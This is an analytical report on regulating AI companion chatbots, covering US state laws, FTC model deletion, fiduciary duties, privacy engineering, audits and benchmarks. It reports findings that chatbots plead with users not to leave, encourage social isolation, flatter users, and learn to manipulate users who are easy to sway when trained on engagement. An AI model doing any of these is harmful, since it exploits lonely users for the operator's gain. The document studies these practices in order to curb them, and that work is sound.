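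Character.AI has argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument as a reason to dismiss a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, saying she was not yet prepared to treat the output as speech. The company settled that case and several others in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

The argument is serious because a law against characters who beg others to stay would also restrict fiction. But the First Amendment gives much less protection to false or misleading commercial claims. A state would have a stronger case for penalizing Maya's false claim about a recording or about privacy than for banning characters from sounding sad.

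### State limits on engagement tactics and advertising

A few states have gone beyond general consumer law. These are some of the most relevant limits:

| Law | Who it protects | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's companion chatbot law, from 2027 | Minors | Manipulative engagement techniques, including simulated loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave |
| Utah's mental health chatbot law, since 2025 | Users of mental health chatbots | Selling or sharing what users write, with some exceptions, and using it to target advertisements |
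| Washington's health data law, since 2024 | Consumers of any age | Collecting or sharing health data without consent, beyond what the service needs, and selling it without signed permission |
| Maryland's privacy law, since 2025 | Consumers of any age | Selling sensitive data, even with consent |

Washington's companion law comes closest to banning the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues studied, which chatbots send when users say goodbye. Unlike the EU's ban, it does not require a regulator to prove that a particular plea caused significant harm. But it protects only minors. In most states, an operator can still have its characters send adults the same pleas unless doing so breaks general consumer law.

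The Utah law is the most direct limit on advertising, but it would cover Maya only if the operator presented her as a source of mental health support or people could reasonably believe she was one. The health data laws are broader. Washington's also covers health information that a company infers, so it could apply to a company's guess that a user has depression as well as to a user's direct statement.

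California has considered stronger rules for companion chatbots. SB 300, which passed a committee of the state Assembly in August 2026, would require measures against manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependence, according to Mills. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Technology companies had objected that its terms were too broad, and Newsom agreed that it might lead to a total ban on minors using such products. A company can't easily prove that a chatbot will never encourage a harmful act, so a vague rule may push it to withdraw the product or check everyone's identity. Age checks also cost money and create more sensitive data. A list of specific tactics, such as Washington's, is less vague but gives companies an incentive to find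 tactics not on it.

Restrictions on advertising may also face a constitutional challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped companies from using pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. The law singled out marketing while allowing many other uses of the same records. A state's ban on advertising based on companion chats would probably be easier to defend if the law also restricted many other uses of the chats.

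In Congress, the main proposals also focus on children. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. The AI LEAD Act, introduced a month earlier, would do more for adults. It would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue over a harmful design much as they can over a faulty car.

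### Model deletion

If a company trains a model on conversations it had no right to use, deleting the conversations does not undo the training. The FTC has therefore sometimes ordered companies to delete the models too, a remedy called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.

The agency first ordered it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data deceptively. The FTC required the firm to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. Three later cases established the remedy more firmly:

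- In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. The FTC said that it had misled people about face recognition and had kept photos after promising to delete them.
- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on data that it had collected from children without their parents' permission.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models built on customers' images after the FTC accused it of using face recognition carelessly in its shops.

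Everalbum is the closest precedent for a companion operator that trains on chats after promising to delete them or keep them private. But these three cases ended in settlements, and the bankrupt Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself, so no court in any of these cases has had to decide whether the FTC could impose the remedy on a company that contests it.

How much an operator would lose by deleting its model would depend on how it built the model. If Maya's operator had adapted an open-weight model, it could return to the original and retrain it on permitted data. A company that had trained its own model from scratch could lose years of work, and could fairly object that this is disproportionate if only a small share of the training data was unlawful. But if the worst penalty is having to delete the raw chats, a company has little to lose by training on them first and dealing with objections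 later.

The regulator also has to know which models were trained on the data. Character.AI has told its buyer that it keeps records of this, but the order could be very hard to enforce against an operator that kept none. In the EU, data protection authorities may order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model if lesser measures are not enough, according to a 2024 opinion by the board that coordinates them. The published part of Italy's Replika decision contains no such order.

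### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to regulate the relationship between companies and users instead of listing forbidden tactics. Doctors and lawyers learn their clients' secrets and know far more than their clients do, so the law forbids them to use that position against the people they serve. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin of Yale argued that some online companies are in a similar position and should have similar, though narrower, duties. He also used this comparison to answer free speech objections. A lawyer has no constitutional right to sell a client's secrets, and Balkin argued that the law could similarly restrict a company that invites people's trust.

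In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed that companies should not use data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Companion chatbots fit this reasoning better than most online services because their operators invite personal trust and gain from it.

Under such a duty, Maya's operator could still charge for the app and store details of the quarrel with Anna. It could not use the user's loneliness to sell a subscription, nor could it train Maya to discourage the user from leaving. The user would not have to prove a psychological injury, a requirement that would defeat many other claims.

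Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company earns money by keeping people online and collecting their data, the interests of shareholders and users conflict, and the directors cannot be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen feared that courts would settle for a weak duty, which would make companies look trustworthy without changing their business model. They preferred measures that change it directly.

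Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits, so a statute could require them to put users first. That resolves the legal conflict, but a company would still have a financial reason to do only what the statute required.

The word "loyalty" is also vague, and companies could reasonably complain about that. A loyal companion might encourage the user to ring Anna, or might respect a decision not to. Few people would want a judge or an operator to decide which is better for them. Richards and Hartzog suggest combining the general duty with rules for particular situations. Rules for companion chatbots could forbid operators to use a character's affection to sell things, and require that characters let people go when they say goodbye.

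## Technical safeguards and independent audits

A law can forbid an operator to exploit users, but engineers still have to build a product that complies, and someone has to check that it does. Each technical safeguard addresses only one practice, so an app could protect messages very well and still train its characters to keep people talking.

| Safeguard | What it interrupts | What it leaves open |
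|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Leaks, sales and profiling of old chats | Anything the operator does before the deadline |
| Full deletion | Use of a chat after the user deletes it | What a trained model has already learned |
| A model on the user's device | Collection of messages | Manipulative replies |
| Private processing on a server | Reading, storing and training on messages | Manipulative replies |
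| No engagement in the reward | Training that favors longer chats | Manipulation learned from fiction or user ratings |
| Limits on unprompted messages | Calling absent users back | Pressure during a chat |
| A neutral reply to every goodbye | Pleas and teasers when users leave | A needy notification an hour later |
| A separate advertising system | Sponsors' influence on replies | Promotion of the operator's own paid plan |

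### Storing less on the operator's servers

If Maya's operator deletes messages after 30 days, a hacker or buyer who gets the records later will not find the message about the care-home fees. But the software also keeps notes so that Maya can remember Anna, and a note such as "back on sertraline" preserves the most sensitive part of a long conversation.

When a user deletes a chat, the operator has to remove any notes and profile based on it, as well as its suppliers' copies. Backups are harder because engineers can't easily take one person's messages out of a copy of a whole database. They can let backups expire on a schedule. They can also encrypt each user's data with a separate key and destroy that key, which makes every copy unreadable at once.

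If the model runs on the user's phone, the messages never have to reach the operator. The main obstacle is the model's size. The smaller models in the trial by Zhan and colleagues took up less than 20 gigabytes each, and the largest about 130. Developers can compress a small model enough to fit on a good phone, but it will probably write less well than a large one on a server, and it will drain the battery. The operator would lose conversations to train on but spend less on computing.

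### How Meta's private processing works

Meta offers a compromise, in which a large model runs on its servers but the company can't read the messages. It launched Incognito Chat for its assistant Meta AI in May 2026, as Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announces. Meta AI is a general assistant, but a companion operator could use the same design. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide last updated in October 2026, explains the steps:

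1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential. This proves that a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp, but not whose copy it is.
2. The phone connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay hides the phone's internet address while the system picks a server, so that Meta can't steer a chosen person to a rigged machine.
3. The server has a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment. Its hardware signs a digital fingerprint of the software running there, and the phone checks this against a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. If they don't match, the phone refuses to connect.
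4. The phone encrypts the message with a key that only the phone and the sealed area hold, and sends it.
5. The model writes its reply inside the sealed area. The software encrypts the reply, sends it back and keeps no copy.

Because the server keeps nothing, the phone has to send the whole conversation again with every message. According to Quartz (2026), locking the phone or leaving the app ends the session, and the AI remembers nothing afterwards. Few people would want a companion like that, but a developer could store the character's memory on the phone and send the relevant notes with each message. The user would then need an encrypted backup, or losing the phone would erase the shared history.

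Some information still gets out. If a reply requires current facts, the model writes a search query of up to 100 characters, which leaves the sealed area unencrypted and goes to Meta and a search company. The query isn't linked to the user's identity, and users can turn searching off.

### What users still have to trust

Users have to trust the chipmakers, AMD and Nvidia, because Meta's design does not protect against a chipmaker that colludes with an attacker. They also have to trust that the software has no serious mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

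In one case, the server loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken the server's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used the file to add code that copied every message, and the phone would still have received a valid fingerprint. In another case, the server's proof of identity didn't show that it was recent. An attacker who broke into one server once could have reused the proof on a fake server indefinitely.

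Meta fixed both. Before the launch, it resolved 16 of the problems, partly addressed four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concludes that such systems can protect privacy if developers are rigorous about details. That is encouraging for Meta's users, but a small companion company would struggle to match the effort.

Researchers can inspect the system's programs, but Meta keeps its models and system prompts private. The log contains fingerprints of the prompts, so researchers can detect a change to a prompt but cannot read its instructions. This limitation matters more for a companion than for a tool that summarizes messages, because Meta could use a secret prompt to make Maya exploit a user's loneliness even if the system guaranteed that nobody at the company ever read about it.

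Strong privacy protections can also destroy evidence. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, warned of a lack of accountability if an AI leads someone astray and neither the user nor Meta can retrieve the chat, according to a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. WhatsApp lets users record and export what they send through private processing, but the feature is off by default and omits messages that are no longer available. A companion app could solve this by storing the full record on the phone, under the user's control.

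### Taking engagement out of the reward

Chai's 2023 reward model predicted whether a user would keep talking. An operator could instead ask some users the next day whether a chat had helped them, and train the reward model on their answers. If a user left the chat to call someone at the chatbot's suggestion, that reply could then count as a success instead of a failure. The delay matters because, as Kirk and colleagues found, people's first ratings overestimate how much they will like a warm chatbot later.

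Next-day answers would be scarcer than clicks, and they would not be safe on their own. Williams and colleagues showed that a model trained on users' approval can learn to manipulate the few who are easy to sway. The operator would therefore also need a check that blocks manipulative replies however well they score:

reply sent = argmax Q(r), for r in S with M(r) < t

Here S is the set of candidate replies, Q(r) is the predicted next-day rating, M(r) is the estimated probability that a reply is manipulative, and t is the highest probability the operator will accept. The reply "You deserve better. I'd never shut you out" could have the highest predicted rating and still be rejected because its M(r) exceeds t. The operator has to choose t, and a low value will also block some harmless affectionate replies.

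If managers test two versions of the chatbot Maya and always release the one with longer sessions, they are selecting for engagement even though the reward model does not score it. The rule against optimizing for engagement has to cover release decisions as well as training.

This might cost a company less than it fears, because Chai's own tests suggest that liking the replies brings people back more than long conversations do.

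### Messages, goodbyes and advertisements

Unprompted messages are easy to limit because the operator's software decides when to send them. The operator could leave them off until the user asks for them and cap their number. Reminders the user requested, such as a question on Friday about a phone call, would still be allowed. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested had default settings that used up users' time or money or reduced their privacy, such as notifications that were already on. The operator could also write the messages in the company's voice instead of the character's, because users may read feelings into them. One person interviewed by Chen and Hiniker thought a companion's unprompted messages might be a sign that it was afraid of being ignored.

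The software could detect when a user is leaving and send one of a few plain replies instead of having the model generate one. It would sometimes make mistakes, for example when one character in a story says goodbye to another, but that drawback is minor.

To keep sponsors out of the replies, an operator can run advertising as a separate system, as in the design by Xu and colleagues, so that the model never sees who is paying. This deals with paid product mentions but not with the subtler kinds of influence that Qiu and Mei describe. They express commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

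influence = P(x | intervention, u, c) − P(x | no intervention, u, c)

In this formula, x is a product, u the user's preferences and c the conversation. If Maya recommended DriftWell in 30 of 100 conversations about poor sleep with the sponsorship, and in 4 of 100 without it, the influence would be 26 percentage points. The operator can measure both rates, but an outsider normally sees only the rate with the sponsorship.

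Users can run their own safeguards. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a tool that flags manipulative patterns in a chatbot's messages. It classifies them with Llama 3.3 70B, a model too large to run on a phone, so a similar tool for companion users would probably have to send their private chats to another server. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that companies flag sharp increases in the time someone spends on an app. That would be easier to do privately, because the phone can count minutes without storing messages.

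### Testing a companion from outside

Auditors can test an app without the company's permission by using it as a customer would, with new accounts and a fixed script. The farewell and Dublin audits both used this method. The Dublin team used artificial voice clips so that the apps would not collect the researchers' own voices.

Auditors can test whether an app treats people differently by varying one detail between test users. Suppose 100 test users tell the chatbot that they are short of money until payday, and another 100 say that they have just been paid. If the chatbot mentions a payday lender to 22 people in the first group and 5 in the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Auditors can also give each account its own email address and track which other companies write to it.

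If auditors see no bad replies in n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. The wellness app Flourish sent no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes in the farewell audit, so its true rate was probably below 1.5%. On an app whose users say goodbye a million times a day, a 1.5% rate would mean 15,000 manipulative replies a day.

New accounts also lack a history, so a two-day test would miss harm that builds up over many replies. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that a single supportive reply may be appropriate, while many replies that encourage someone to withdraw from other people can strengthen an unhealthy reliance. The test user's identity matters too. The Dublin researchers registered as a man looking for female characters, and they note that other settings might have produced different content.

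### Benchmarks for dependence and manipulation

Benchmarks use software instead of human testers, so they can cover far more conversations. *INTIMA* (2025) consists of 368 prompts based on what people wrote on Reddit about their relationships with AI. It tests whether a model's replies encourage companionship or maintain boundaries.

The most extensive recent results come from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. It used three situations for each behavior, each adapted for a teenager and an adult. One AI model played the user for up to six turns and pushed the tested model toward the behavior. Another model judged whether the behavior had occurred.

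The models avoided harmful behavior in 53.1% of tests across all subjects, from health to creativity. On the part called Emotional Dependence, they did so in only 35.0% of tests, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 59.7%. The table gives the average for four behaviors from that part and from a set of child-safety tests.

| Harmful behavior | Conversations in which models avoided it |
|---|---|
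| Inviting the user to come back or continue | 1.7% |
| Using pet names or endearments | 13.3% |
| Encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Flattering the user excessively | 36.7% |

In one conversation, a simulated user felt unheard after their sister responded to their work stress with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first explained how its replies differed from human understanding. When the user pushed the comparison further, it called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation."

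The simulated users were pushy, so these scores don't estimate everyday behavior. Reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they checked. The 1.7% may also depend as much on the criterion as on the models, because a polite "I'm here if you need me" could count as an invitation to return.

The choice of judge is another weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations and was also one of the ten models tested. It and the related GPT-5.6 Terra had the best overall scores for avoiding harm. Claude Sonnet 5, which came first on Emotional Dependence, also simulated the users. A benchmark that companies might use in their marketing should have an independent judge, although these results do not prove favoritism. Human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases when several of them rated the same conversations, but that check covered only four behaviors,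 none from Emotional Dependence.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested models directly, without the system prompts, memory and filters of a finished product, which is the biggest limitation of their results for companion apps. A companion built on the best model could behave better than the model did, or much worse. The results are still useful to an operator choosing a model, because scores on avoiding harm to social relationships ranged from 17.3% to 83.3%. Developers can evidently do a lot to prevent behavior that causes this harm.

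### What only internal access can reveal

Outside tests can show that Maya pleads with users, but not whether anyone trained it to. To find that out, an auditor would need to see the reward model's predictions, past versions of the system prompt and the contracts with sponsors.

Experiments on users are especially hard for outsiders to detect. If a company sends teasers to half its users and plain goodbyes to the rest, an outsider with ten accounts will see some of each and may attribute the difference to chance. The company's records would show who was in each group, what the company measured and which version it kept, so they would be the best evidence of intent.

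Companies can give auditors access to confidential material without publishing it. When the security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Meta's Private Processing, its work covered the system prompt templates for message summaries. A companion chatbot operator could let an auditor read its prompts and experiment records on similar terms. The auditor would need to choose what to examine, since the company could otherwise offer its privacy engineering for review and leave out its training targets.

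### Who adopts safeguards without being forced

Meta introduced Incognito Chat for a commercial reason as well as a principled one. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said many people felt uneasy about sharing personal information with the company but still wanted answers. Privacy could therefore attract conversations that Meta would otherwise never get. But the mode is optional, and Meta may still use ordinary chats with its AI to personalize advertising. The company does not appear to have published figures on the mode's usage or revenue.

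Other companies have each adopted a single measure. Anthropic keeps Claude free of advertising, and OpenAI does the same for its more expensive ChatGPT plans, so users or their employers pay to avoid ads. Flourish lets people leave, but its commercial results are not public. The clearest figures come from Chai, which took the opposite approach and reports annual revenue of over $100 million. No operator has published a comparison, so Chai's revenue doesn't prove that a more restrained app would fail.

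Companies are most likely to adopt the safeguards that also save them money or trouble. Running models on users' phones cuts their computing bills, and removing the chatbot's pleas for users to stay avoids angering them. But a company that stops trying to lengthen sessions may lose revenue if its rivals don't do the same, and its users may never notice the benefit.
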